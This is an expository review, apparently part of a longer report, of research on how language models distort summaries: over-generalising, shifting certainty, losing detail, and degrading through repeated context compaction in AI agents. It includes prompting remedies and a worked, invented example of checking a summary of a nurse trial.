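Frequency alone doesn't explain which generics models accept. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, start from a puzzle about people, who accept "Lions have manes" but reject "Lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes. What matters, besides how common a property is, is how well it sets the category apart. In an earlier study, people's ratings of statements such as "Ducks lay eggs" followed this formula:

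$$A = -1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C - 0.01PC$$

$A$ is acceptability, from −3 to +3. $P$ is how likely a member of the category is to have the property, from 0 to 100, and $C$ is how strongly the property points to the category, from −3 to +3. When $P$ is only 10, $A$ is −1.4 if $C$ is 0, but +1.2 if $C$ is 2.5. That is why people accept "Mosquitoes carry malaria" even though few mosquitoes do.

Twelve models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, combined the two factors in much the same way, though less clearly. Their ratings depended most on whether they classified the statement as factually true. Unlike the people in earlier studies, they did not give higher ratings to statements about striking or dangerous properties.

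The formula suggests how a trial result that holds for a minority of patients could become a general claim. If a drug relieves symptoms in a fifth of patients and a placebo relieves them in almost none, relief is uncommon but strongly linked to the drug, so "the drug relieves symptoms" may seem acceptable. This is an extrapolation, because the models rated everyday statements and wrote no summaries. The formula also doesn't explain why a model would write the generic sentence when the source contains a narrower one.

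### Which stage of training?

If preference training makes wording more common and less specific, the change should appear at that stage. Before it, a model goes through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict text, and usually *supervised fine-tuning*, in which it imitates example answers. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through all three stages. At each stage a model wrote 20 short stories for each of ten prompts. The untrained base model of the other family then read the stories, and the researchers recorded how surprising it found each word on average:

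$$\text{Surprise} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the reading model gave to the $i$-th of the story's $n$ words or word pieces. Fine-tuning cut surprise by 24.9% for Zephyr and 9.2% for OLMo-2. After preference training, the stories were still 24.0% and 7.0% less surprising than the base models' stories, so almost all of the change came from imitating example answers. On a different measure, preference training did continue the trend, making the stories more familiar to each family's own final model.

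Other studies trace the change to different stages of training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes earlier work in which fine-tuning preserved the variety of a model's answers and preference training reduced it. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) found no significant difference in style between four base models and the versions trained from them, and concludes that the "AI voice" already exists after pretraining. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a model's prose style could come from pretraining and its narrow choice of answers from later training.

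The first two causes may also reinforce each other. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that human raters tend to favour text to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when both answers are equally correct. Preference training on such ratings would make common phrases even more common. Nik Khah and Bahreini found little sign that training gave their model judges a stronger preference for predictable stories, which might have added to this effect. With only ten prompts, they could not rule out a shift of about five percentage points for the pairs that differed most.

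### Human habits

Models learn from human writing, and people overstate findings too. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that about 30% of scientific findings become inflated as they pass through the media. Scientists also overstate findings in their own papers, often unintentionally, according to Peters and colleagues. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models absorb this tendency from their training text, as they do gender or racial bias.

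If models copy the conventions of each kind of writing, the changes they make should vary with the kind of text they are asked to produce, and in tests by Belem and colleagues they did. News versions changed certainty more than paraphrases did, and radiology sentences, which follow firm conventions for expressing doubt, mostly changed less than scientific findings.

Copying can't easily explain the size of the effect, though. Even the best of the five main models changed the certainty of claims nearly twice as often as the human news sentences did. The models also broadened claims significantly, unlike the experts who summarised medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*. Perhaps the models copied looser writers. Generalised conclusions were far more common in the general science abstracts that Peters and Chin-Yee collected than in the medical ones, so a model that summarised a medical paper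 in the style of general science writing would often over-generalise.

This explanation accounts less well for differences between models. Llama 3.3 broadened about five times as many medical abstracts as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Companies rarely publish their full training data, but large models presumably learn from much of the same public text. If so, something later in training must strengthen the habit in one model or suppress it in another.

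### The model's own beliefs

A model might also shift a claim towards what it learned in training. If most of its training text supports a treatment, it might report a trial's cautious findings about that treatment too confidently. It might also understate findings in favour of a treatment that most of the text rejects.

Belem and colleagues tested whether models' beliefs drive these changes, using the scientific findings from their main experiments. They asked each model whether it supported or opposed each claim and how certain it was, then combined the answers into one score. If beliefs drove the changes, the claims a model supported most should have gained the most certainty in its rewrites. The rank correlation between the score and the gain in certainty was about −0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is close to zero and in the opposite direction.

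That is strong evidence against belief as the main reason for changes in certainty, but the test did not measure changes in scope, so belief could still explain those. Abassy and colleagues found that judged truth had the most influence on whether a model accepted a generic, so a model may be more likely to write "statins reduce heart attacks" than a generic it considers false. Nobody seems to have compared models' beliefs with the generics in their summaries, or with how much the models soften political articles.

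### Summary length

The simplest cause is lack of room. Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, measured how long summaries become when an AI agent's record grows. In May 2026 they reported results for Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and two open-weight OpenAI models, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B. The averages for some of the lengths they tested were:

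| Source, in tokens | Summary, in tokens | Summary as a share of source |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 981 | 47.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,297 | 15.8% |
| 32,768 | 1,391 | 4.2% |
| 98,304 | 3,015 | 3.1% |

The source grew 48 times longer, while the summary grew only about three times longer. Suppose a record contains one important detail per 100 tokens and a summary needs 50 tokens to report each one properly. The shortest record would have about 20 details, and its summary would have room for nearly all of them. The longest would have about 983, with room for 60, or 6%, in its summary. The model would have to leave most details out or cover groups of them with a general phrase.

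Cim and colleagues suggest that models learn a typical summary length in training, because the example summaries in standard collections are often about 500 tokens long. They did not examine the models' training data, and their results only partly fit this explanation. When they asked for summaries of a roughly 4,000-token source at lengths from one sentence to three paragraphs, the summaries stayed between about 400 and 600 tokens. But summaries of even the shortest sources were nearly 1,000 tokens long.

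The averages are also rough, since the same model could write summaries of very different lengths from the same text, especially a long one. But the main result agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that humans' lead over models in informativeness was three times as large for the longest research papers as for the shortest. Length may not fully explain either result, because a model may also have more trouble finding the right passage in a long text.

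Lack of space explains little of what goes wrong when models summarise short sources. The dulaglutide summary had room for most of the details it lost, and models made many single findings sound more certain in rewrites that were no shorter than the originals.

### Which cause could explain which change

The five causes make different predictions:

| Proposed cause | Vague wording | Over-generalisation | Slant towards the user |
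|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Yes, if scores favour it | Yes, if raters like broad, confident claims | Yes, if raters reward agreement |
| Common phrasing | Yes | Yes, through generics | Only if the user's words make agreement more likely |
| Human habits | In part | Yes | Weakly |
| The model's own beliefs | No | Possibly | No, since the slant would be the same for every user |
| Limited length | Yes | Only when it cuts a condition | No |

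Preference training is the only one of these causes that could easily make models generalise, soften and agree, which may be why people blame it so often. But it doesn't necessarily explain the faults in a particular summary. If a summary of a 200-page report is vague, the report's length is probably a bigger factor, while a slant that follows the user's stated opinion points to preference training or to the way the product uses personal information.

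Softening is the least well explained change. Graders may dislike harsh language, safety training may steer models away from painful subjects, or a browser's hidden instructions may specify a neutral tone. Such instructions would explain why Edge softened anger more than Chrome or Comet did. No published test separates these three possible causes.

### The missing experiment

No study has yet isolated the cause of any of these changes in summaries. Comparing finished models from different companies can't isolate it, because the models differ in data, size and training all at once. A better experiment would have one model summarise the same sources before and after preference training.

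The OLMo-2 models would suit this test because their developers have released a version from every stage of training. Each version could summarise the same 200 texts, including abstracts, opinion columns and long reports, at the same temperature. All versions would have the same word limit, since preference training may change the length of summaries and longer ones have room for more detail. Each version would summarise some of the texts twice, with the user stating opposite opinions in the two requests. Raters who didn't know which version wrote each summary would count exact details, vague details, claims broader than the source's and lost hedges. They would also assess how much the paired summaries differ.

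The results would point to different causes depending on when the changes appeared:

- If the base model's summaries are already vague and over-general, the cause lies in pretraining, through common phrasing or human habits.
- If the changes arrive with fine-tuning, the example answers are the likely cause.
- If they arrive with preference training, the ratings or the reward model are to blame.

Base models have not learned to follow instructions, so they might lose detail simply by summarising badly. Nik Khah and Bahreini faced a similar problem and first checked that each of their judges could tell an intact story from a scrambled one. A summary test would need its own check, such as whether the summary covers the right subject. The most reliable comparison would be between the fine-tuned and preference-trained versions, since both can follow a request.

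The number of texts matters too. If preference training broadens $B$ texts and narrows $N$, a simple test of whether the difference could be chance is

$$z = \frac{B-N}{\sqrt{B+N}}$$

A value above about 1.96 is unlikely to arise by chance. If 20 of 100 texts were broadened and 10 narrowed, the value would be 1.83, just too low. The same proportions in 200 texts would give 2.58.

Researchers could then test whether the content of the ratings matters or only the training method. They would make two copies of the fine-tuned model and train one on ordinary preference data and the other on the same data plus pairs in which a specific summary is rated above a vague one. If only the first copy became vaguer, the ratings would be the cause, and developers could fix the problem by changing them. Results from a small open model might not hold for the largest commercial models, but the companies that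 build those have earlier versions of them and could run the same comparison.

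## Asking for a summary that keeps the detail

Users can control how they ask for a summary and what they do with the answer. They can choose the wording of the request, the temperature if the product offers it, and whether to use a single request or several steps. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from models that newer ones have since replaced.

### The wording of the request

Asking a model to be accurate can make its summary more likely to over-generalise. Peters and Chin-Yee compared three requests. One only asked for a summary. Another added "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", a phrase that had improved accuracy in an earlier study. The third told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies. Compared with the plain request, the accuracy request nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26).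 The step-by-step request made no significant difference overall.

The models responded very differently, though. The table gives the percentage of summaries with generalised conclusions, for 100 medical abstracts of which 20 had such conclusions themselves:

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
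| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

With the accuracy request, DeepSeek's excess over the abstracts rose from 26 points to 67, too large a change to be chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11 points to 4, but a difference of seven summaries in a hundred could easily be chance. The step-by-step wording helped only Llama 3.3.

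Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the accuracy request may work like telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they say this remains to be tested. Another possibility is that the word "inaccuracies" doesn't specify which changes to avoid. Changing "lowered" to "lowers" may not count as an inaccuracy in most of the text a model has learned from. That would explain why the request didn't help, but not why it made the summaries worse.

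Naming the property to preserve has worked somewhat better. Belem and colleagues added three short instructions, one after another, to their requests for rewrites of single scientific findings: preserve the meaning of the text, do not hallucinate, and "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text." With all three, the share of sentences whose certainty changed fell from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news rewrites, averaged over five models.

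The third instruction seems to have done most to stop models adding certainty. In paraphrases, the first two cut the share of sentences that became more certain only from 26.7% to 24.6%, and the third cut it to 19.4%. Subtracting these figures from the totals gives the share that became less certain:

| Paraphrases, in per cent | More certain | Less certain | Difference | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
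| Original request | 26.7 | 23.9 | +2.8 | 50.6 |
| With all three instructions | 19.4 | 20.7 | −1.3 | 40.1 |

The two kinds of error now almost cancel out, so the average paraphrase is about as certain as the average source sentence, but individual paraphrases can still be wrong. If one patient's report turns "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia" and another's does the reverse, the errors cancel out in the average, but both reports are wrong. Belem and colleagues draw the same distinction and conclude that the instructions rebalanced the errors instead of preventing them. The judge's mistakes probably account for some of the remaining 40%. The tests used single sentences, so the instructions might have more or less effect on a summary of a whole paper.

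Instructions to preserve something may also prevent additions better than removals. For *Voice Under Revision* (2026), van Nuenen had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories in March 2026. One request was to improve the story while preserving its meaning, and another was to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone. Van Nuenen measured 13 features of style, such as word length, contractions and the use of "I".

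With the first request, the rewrites differed from the originals by an average of 1.11 standard deviations per feature. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice cut this by 32%, to 0.76, but 85% of the features still moved in the same direction as before. This request more than halved the rise in emotional words and in word length, but it reduced the removal of first-person pronouns and function words (such as "of" and "the") by only 10% to 15%. The models also kept removing words such as "because" and "therefore", a loss that would matter in a summary of an argument.

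These were rewrites, so the models didn't have to shorten anything. A summary has to leave things out, which probably makes it harder to stop a model from removing details. That is a reason to tell the model exactly which details to keep, instead of just asking it to be faithful.

General warnings about tone helped little in tests by Alessa and colleagues, who tried 15 remedies for summaries on three small open-weight models. The simplest was an instruction to be an unbiased summarizer, preserve the original sentiment and not omit the middle. On interviews, it was the only remedy that reduced sentiment changes in all three models, but by just 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points. On product reviews, the share of summaries with a changed sentiment rose from 14.9% to 24.0% for Llama 3.2 3B and fell from 34.5% to 25.5% for Phi-3 Mini.

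All 15 remedies made Llama 3.2 3B worse on reviews and Phi-3 Mini better. Because such different remedies all moved each model in the same direction, the cause may be something they share, such as a new prompt format, rather than the remedies themselves. According to ScienceBlog, no remedy in the published version of the study worked in every case either.

Longer instructions may help a little. Liu and colleagues compared a one-sentence request for a summary with their usual prompts, which included a format, quality criteria and guidance on the subject. On 120 of the sources, raters preferred the human summary to a model's on informativeness in 75% of comparisons with the one-sentence prompt and 71% with the detailed one. On faithfulness, the figures were 74% and 68%. If each source counts as one comparison, a rate of 70% has a standard error of about four percentage points. Averaging over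 five models and three raters should make the real error smaller, but the gain could still be partly chance.

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers add a hidden instruction to report findings in the past tense, though they did not test it. Users can easily include the same instruction in a request, and it addresses a common problem, since models often change findings from the past tense to the present. If the summary is for lay readers, the user should also ask the model to say who took part in the study.

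### Temperature

Peters and Chin-Yee also advise setting the temperature to 0 for important work. They collected 400 summaries of abstracts at that setting, through programming interfaces, and found generalised conclusions "76% less likely" than at 0.7. As elsewhere in the paper, the percentage is a reduction in the odds. If half the summaries generalised at 0.7, 19% would at 0, and if 89% did, as with Llama 3.3, 66% would at 0. The paper's regression figures imply that the true reduction in the odds could be from about 50% to 88%.

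Belem and colleagues found the opposite for distortions of certainty. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, these distortions increased by 9% to 20%, depending on the model, with the largest increase in Llama 3.3. Most of the extra changes made the text more certain. The researchers note that earlier studies had found less distortion of other kinds at lower temperatures.

Two other tests found that temperature had hardly any effect. In Liu and colleagues' test, human-written summaries won about as often on informativeness and faithfulness whether the model's temperature was 0, 0.3 or 0.7, with win rates differing by at most one percentage point. Van Nuenen had models rewrite 50 stories at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.0, and each model changed much the same features by much the same amounts at all three (correlations above 0.96).

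| Test | Task | What it measured | Effect of temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Chin-Yee | Summaries of abstracts | Generalised conclusions | Far fewer than at 0.7 |
| Belem and colleagues | Rewrites of single sentences | Changes in certainty | More than at 1 |
| Liu and colleagues | Summaries of five kinds of source | Raters' preferences | Almost none |
| Van Nuenen | Rewrites of personal stories | Changes in style | Almost none |

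The first two results don't strictly contradict each other. A lower temperature could in principle make a summary both narrower in scope and more certain, for example by changing "enoxaparin may be more effective than aspirin" to "enoxaparin was more effective in these patients". Neither study measured both scope and certainty in the same texts. The models also differed. Peters and Chin-Yee ran only GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2, Llama 3.3 and Claude 2 through programming interfaces, and four of Belem and colleagues' five models are newer.

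A simpler explanation may be that, with so little randomness at temperature 0, a model mostly uses its most likely wording. A low temperature should then help if that wording stays close to the source, but do harm if it is a phrase such as "researchers have discovered". This is a guess, but it would also explain why the effect varies between models and tasks.

Setting the temperature to 0 may not preserve the scope and certainty of a source's claims. It more dependably reduces the differences between repeated runs, which makes it easier to compare two prompts. Someone producing hundreds of summaries of one kind could summarise 20 sources at two temperatures and count the faults. For a single summary, checking the output is a better use of time.

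### Writing from a list

Liu and colleagues also tested a method in which the model first lists the three to five most important claims in the source, then finds the evidence for each, and then writes the summary from the list. Compared with the human summaries, the models' summaries improved slightly on informativeness and faithfulness but became less concise. The human summaries' win rate fell from 71% to 66% on informativeness and from 68% to 65% on faithfulness. As with the longer prompts, the changes are small enough that they could be partly due to chance.

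Five claims are too few for many purposes. The maintenance report on the two water pumps has 12 details in six sentences, and a list of its main claims might well leave out the half-load limit. Users can ask the model for a longer list, but that list will probably miss whatever the summary would have missed. A list written by the user avoids this problem, although none of the studies in this section tests one.

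### Adding detail at a fixed length

An older method, Chain of Density, tackles vague wording directly. Adams, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *From Sparse to Dense* and tested it with GPT-4 on 100 news articles. The model first writes a deliberately vague summary of about 80 words. It then picks one to three named items from the article that the summary lacks, such as people, places or numbers, and rewrites the summary to include them without making it longer. It makes room by merging sentences and cutting phrases like "this article discusses". The model repeats this step until it has rewritten the summary four times, producing all five versions from a single prompt.

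| Summary | Length in tokens | Named items | Named items per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Density, first | 72 | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| Chain of Density, third | 67 | 9.9 | 14.8 |
| Chain of Density, fifth | 72 | 12.1 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4, ordinary request | 70 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| Human | 60 | 8.8 | 15.1 |

The fifth summary has roughly 40% more named items than a summary from an ordinary request, which has 8.5 in about the same space. It has almost twice as many as the first summary, but that comparison is less fair because the first was vague on purpose. The later summaries also covered more of the middle and end of the article.

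Denser summaries are harder to read. Four of the researchers each chose the best of five increasingly dense summaries for every article. The second summary got the most first-place votes (30.8%), but 61% of the votes went to the third, fourth or fifth. The four agreed very little on individual articles (kappa 0.11). GPT-4, which wrote the summaries, rated the first 4.96 out of 5 for coherence and the fifth 4.61. Adams and colleagues conclude that people prefer a density close to that of human summaries.

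One of their examples, about a Formula One crash, also loses a detail, although the prompt told the model to keep every earlier one. In the fourth summary, the crash causes "front wing damage" to one car and "rear-end damage" to the other. The fifth adds the lap number and a team name but says only that the crash caused damage.

The method also counts names and numbers but not conditions or hedges, so a summary could include the drug, the hospital and the dose and still change "may help" to "helps". For a current model, one or two follow-up requests for specific missing details seem more useful than four rewrites to make the summary denser.

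### Summarising in parts

A user can also split a long text, summarise each part and combine the results. Alessa and colleagues tested this by dividing each text into three and giving each third an equal share of the summary's length. For Llama 3 8B on product reviews, the summary's average similarity to the three parts of the source rose from 0.843 to 0.910. But the one-line warning about bias raised it to 0.889 without any splitting, so much of the gain may not come from splitting.

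Splitting also made some results worse. On interviews, all three models changed the sentiment more often, with the share of summaries affected rising from 21.9% to 26.6% for Llama 3 8B. Splitting was meant to reduce the share of summaries that leaned towards the beginning of the text, but on reviews that share more than doubled for the same model, from 7.0% to 15.1%.

These texts were all under 4,000 tokens, so the models had little trouble fitting them in. The method makes more sense for a long document with natural divisions. When Cunningham and colleagues had models summarise a parliamentary debate speech by speech, coverage of the middle speeches improved. Each speech made sense on its own, but a third of a research paper doesn't, because the results may be in one part and the limits on them in another. A model given only the results can't keep a condition that appears ten pages later.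 When a report is split, its scope and limitations should therefore be included with every part.

### A second pass

The other common method is to have the model correct its own draft. Liu and colleagues gave each model the source and its first summary, and told it to find factual errors, missing key claims and unjustified statements, then revise. The human summaries' win rate against the models' summaries fell from 68% to 64% on faithfulness, the lowest of any method they tried. On informativeness it fell from 71% to 69%, a smaller drop than when the model wrote from a list. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models tended to delete uncertain content, sometimes at the cost of coverage, which would mean that a second pass is better at removing doubtful statements than at restoring missing ones.

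A second pass can restore a lost detail only if the model still has the source. Alessa and colleagues tested a remedy in which the model criticised its draft, then rewrote it to "remove any bias" and cover the beginning, middle and end equally. The rewrite prompt included the draft but not the original text. On interviews, the share of summaries with a changed sentiment moved by at most 1.5 points, up in one model and down in the other two. Another remedy that did include the source at this stage performed about the same. Both tests measured only sentiment and position, so they don't show whether either remedy restored numbers or conditions.

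Belem and colleagues suggest giving feedback on individual rewrites, using a checker that compares each one with its source and rejects any that change the level of certainty. They propose this for developers and have not tested it, but a user can do something similar by hand. Asking "What did you leave out?" relies on the model to identify its own omissions, and when Edward Ross tried it, Copilot missed the same character twice. With a specific request, such as "Add the number of patients who had headaches in each group", the user can see at once whether the model has done it.

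Some remedies directly control the model's word choices as it writes, which an ordinary chatbot doesn't let users do. Alessa and colleagues tested one that multiplied the probability of negative words by 0.3. It gave Llama 3 8B its lowest rate of changed sentiment on reviews, 13.6%, down from 14.5% with no remedy, but raised the rate on interviews from 21.9% to 24.9%. It also seems a poor idea in principle, since a fair summary of a complaint needs negative words.

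### A complete procedure

These results support a procedure that relies more on the user's own list than on the model's judgement:

1. **List what must survive.** Before reading any summary, note the details that the reader needs from the source. For a study, these usually include who took part, the size of the effect, the time, the comparison and the level of certainty.
2. **Request the summary.** State the reader and the length, and include the list. Leave out your own opinion, since it can change which facts the model includes.
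3. **Compare in both directions.** Look for each listed detail in the summary, then look for support in the source for each sentence of the summary.
4. **Repair.** Name each fault and say what the text should contain, or correct it by hand.
5. **Check again.** Reread the whole summary, since a repair can introduce a new fault.

None of the studies above tested the five steps together. The procedure takes longer than reading a short source, so it suits summaries that other people will rely on.

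Suppose a hospital manager has to decide whether to buy special glasses for nurses on night shifts. An assistant wants to summarise this (invented) abstract for the manager:

> We tested whether wearing light-emitting glasses for 30 minutes before a night shift reduces sleepiness. We randomly assigned 84 nurses at two Danish hospitals to bright glasses or to similar glasses with a dim red light, 42 to each. After four weeks, sleepiness at 4 a.m. was 1.1 points lower on a nine-point scale with the bright glasses (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.9). Reaction times did not differ. Eleven nurses with bright glasses and three with dim ones reported headaches. The glasses may reduce sleepiness during night shifts, but we did not measure errors at work, and most participants were under 40.

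The manager needs the benefit, the side effects and the limits of the study, but can do without the confidence interval and the colour of the dim light. The assistant puts the necessary details in the request:

> Summarise the abstract below in at most 90 words for a hospital manager. Keep these details:
>
> - 84 nurses at two Danish hospitals, most of them under 40
> - bright glasses compared with dim ones, for 30 minutes before a shift
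> - sleepiness 1.1 points lower on a nine-point scale, at 4 a.m., after four weeks
> - no difference in reaction times
> - headaches in 11 of 42 nurses with bright glasses and 3 of 42 with dim ones
> - no measurement of errors at work
>
> Keep the authors' level of certainty. Report the results in the past tense. Do not add advice that the authors don't give.

A good model might get all of this right the first time. To show how the check works, here is an invented summary with several faults:

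> A trial of 84 nurses at two Danish hospitals found that light-emitting glasses reduce sleepiness on night shifts. After four weeks, nurses who wore them for 30 minutes before work scored 1.1 points lower on a nine-point sleepiness scale than nurses with dim glasses. Reaction times were similar. Some nurses reported headaches. The study did not measure errors at work. The glasses are a promising option for hospitals that want to improve safety on night shifts.

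It reads well, and every number in it is correct. The comparison still finds five faults:

| Abstract | Summary | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| "may reduce sleepiness" | "found that" they "reduce sleepiness" | Hedge dropped |
| At 4 a.m. | No time of night | Omission |
| Most participants under 40 | No ages | Omission |
| Headaches in 11 nurses against 3 | "Some nurses reported headaches" | Vague wording |
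| No advice and no evidence about safety | "a promising option" to "improve safety" | Added recommendation |

The assistant can find the omissions and the vague wording by checking the list against the summary, but it finds the added recommendation only by checking the summary's last sentence against the abstract. The recommendation is the most serious fault, because a manager might buy the glasses to prevent mistakes, and the study didn't measure mistakes.

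The assistant then asks for specific repairs:

> Say that the glasses may reduce sleepiness. Add that the scores are from 4 a.m. and that most of the nurses were under 40. Give the number of nurses with headaches in each group. Delete the last sentence. Change nothing else.

Suppose the model makes all these changes, but now writes that sleepiness at 4 a.m. "fell by 1.1 points" with the bright glasses. That is a new error. The abstract compares the two groups after four weeks and doesn't say how sleepy either group was at the start. Sleepiness could have fallen by two points in one group and by 0.9 in the other. The assistant finds this on the second check and corrects it by hand:

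> Light-emitting glasses may reduce sleepiness on night shifts, according to a trial of 84 nurses, mostly under 40, at two Danish hospitals. The nurses wore bright or dim glasses for 30 minutes before work. After four weeks, sleepiness at 4 a.m. was 1.1 points lower on a nine-point scale with the bright glasses. Reaction times did not differ. Headaches affected 11 of 42 nurses with bright glasses and 3 of 42 with dim ones. The trial did not measure errors at work.

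Adding the missing details made this version only six words longer than the faulty one (82 words against 76). Deleting the recommendation freed most of the space they needed.

### When to quote instead

Quoting is better than summarising when what the reader should do depends on the exact wording. "Pump B must stay at or below half load until the new bearing is in" is already short, and any paraphrase risks losing the limit or when it ends. Contract terms, doses, diagnoses and hedges are also better quoted, as are testimony and angry complaints, where the wording is part of the evidence.

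None of the studies in this section tests whether asking a model for key quotations produces better summaries. But a quotation is easy to check because a user can search the source for the exact words, while checking a paraphrase takes judgement. The search is still necessary because a model can alter a sentence and still present it as a quotation.

An exact quotation can also mislead if it leaves out part of the sentence. The invented abstract contains the words "The glasses may reduce sleepiness during night shifts", but the same sentence adds that the researchers did not measure errors at work. It is safest to quote the whole sentence and read the next one.

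## What happens when summaries are summarised again

Organisations often build reports in layers. A technician reports on a pump, a supervisor condenses a week of such reports, and head office condenses a month of the supervisor's summaries. If a language model writes each summary from the layer below, "pump B must stay at or below half load" might become "pump B is running at reduced load" and then "minor pump issues". The first summary already omits the half-load limit, so a model working only from that summary can't restore it.

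AI agents also re-summarise their own records, through a process called context compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) explains that Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and other popular agents continue from the compacted text, so each later compaction starts from a text that already contains the earlier summary. The agents often keep the full history in storage, but rereading it is slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that using Claude Fable 5 to condense 800,000 tokens of history to 100,000 would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes, far too long to do before every reply. Codex warns users that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

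### How the loss accumulates

Suppose that a share $r_i$ of the details that reach round $i$ survive it. The share left after $n$ rounds is

$$K_n = r_1 \times r_2 \times \cdots \times r_n$$

If each round of summarising keeps 80% of the details, three rounds keep 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and ten keep 11%. A summary that looks acceptable on its own can therefore be a poor basis for another.

In practice, the rate of loss needn't be constant. It may slow down after the first round if the details that survive are prominent ones that later rounds also keep. It speeds up if each summary has to be shorter than the last, or if new material competes for the space. Some competition is likely in any long project, because summaries grow much more slowly than their sources.

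Later rounds can't recover what an earlier one dropped. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) expresses this with a standard result from information theory. If $X$ is the original text, $Z$ a summary of it and $A$ the answer to some later question, then

$$I(A;Z) \le I(A;X)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A model may still guess a missing detail from general knowledge, but the guess will usually be whatever is most common.

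A detail can also disappear because of its position. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) follows one fact, a user's favourite skincare brand, through a running summary that GPT-6 Luna rewrote after each session. In session 8, the brand was 40% of the way through a 340-word summary. By session 30, it was 93% of the way through 1,255 words. The next five rewrites all exceeded the word limit, so the program cut text from the end of each, and the brand disappeared. By session 50, the only line about skincare was about the user's niece.

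### Twenty constraints over three rounds

*Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, March 2026) contains the best-known measurements of repeated compaction. Zahn and Chana wrote an 88-turn conversation about a software project and included 20 constraints, each mentioned once, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three. A model summarised the conversation, more work followed, and the model summarised the result again. The table gives percentages averaged over five runs. The last column divides each round's correct share by the previous round's.

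| Round | Total compression | Correct | Partly correct | Lost | Correct constraints that survived the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 times | 91 | 9 | 0 | 91 |
| 2 | 17 times | 62 | 1 | 37 | 68 |
| 3 | 31 times | 46 | 1 | 53 | 74 |

Of the constraints still correct at the start of each round, the first round therefore damaged 9%, the second 32% and the third 26%. If 77% had survived every round, the final result would have been the same, but 77% would have been correct after the first round, not 91%. The first summary lost no constraint completely, so someone who checked only that summary would have had little reason to worry about the next.

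The summaries got shorter with each round, so repetition was not the only thing that changed. The original conversation had about 23,000 characters. If the compression figures refer to that length, the summaries had roughly 2,600, 1,400 and 700 characters, or 128, 68 and 37 per constraint. Some of the loss may come from the lack of room and would then have occurred in one pass too. Zahn and Chana did not compress the conversation 31-fold in a single step for comparison.

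When a constraint was gone, the model used the usual default without expressing doubt. Zahn and Chana had chosen only constraints that differed from the default, so every guess was wrong. In an ordinary project some of these guesses would be right, but the constraints people need to write down are the unusual ones, for which the default is wrong.

### Two thousand facts in 3,000 characters

Zahn and Chana also report that a single compaction lost 60% of 2,000 stored facts. Each fact was an invented drug measurement, for example that compound DRG-0042 had a binding affinity of 47.3 nM for target TGT-017. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to reduce 111,000 characters of these facts to about 3,000, which leaves about 1.5 characters per fact, while the number "47.3" alone takes four. The test therefore mainly shows the effect of the space limit, and a careful human writer would also have failed it.

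It is harder to explain how 40% of the facts could survive. Even in a form as terse as "DRG-0042 TGT-017 47.3", only about 136 facts, or 7%, fit into 3,000 characters. The 40% comes from one run in which the model answered eight of 20 questions correctly. If the summary held 7% of the facts, the model would get eight or more right by luck about once in 30,000 tries.

Perhaps the summary was longer than stated, the invented data followed a pattern that the summary could describe, or the model still had access to some of the original. Zahn and Chana don't explain the result, and their paper has a placeholder instead of a link to the code. The result is even more surprising given their comparison of four models, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 25% of questions after the text had shrunk to half its length and none after it had shrunk to a fifth, a tenth or a twentieth. It's safest not to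 use the 60% as an estimate of what compaction usually loses.

For all 12 questions it failed, the model answered that it did not have the information rather than inventing something, which is mildly reassuring. A direct question can therefore reveal a missing fact, but nobody asks about a missing constraint, so its loss can go unnoticed.

Tirmazi and colleagues ran a similar test with better controls. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses to compact and told it that later questions would only ask whether particular addresses were on the list. The summaries were under 1,900 characters long and described the list in general terms, mentioning phishing links, well-known sites and pages about Canadian hockey. Using these summaries, the model answered wrongly 50.5% to 55.5% of the time over three runs, about the same as guessing. With the full list in view, it was wrong 2% of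 the time.

Lack of space was only part of the problem here. A Bloom filter of the same size, which is a compact code for testing whether an item is in a set, would be wrong about a third of the time. The model used its few characters on a description that fitted thousands of addresses and identified hardly any.

### Repeated paraphrasing

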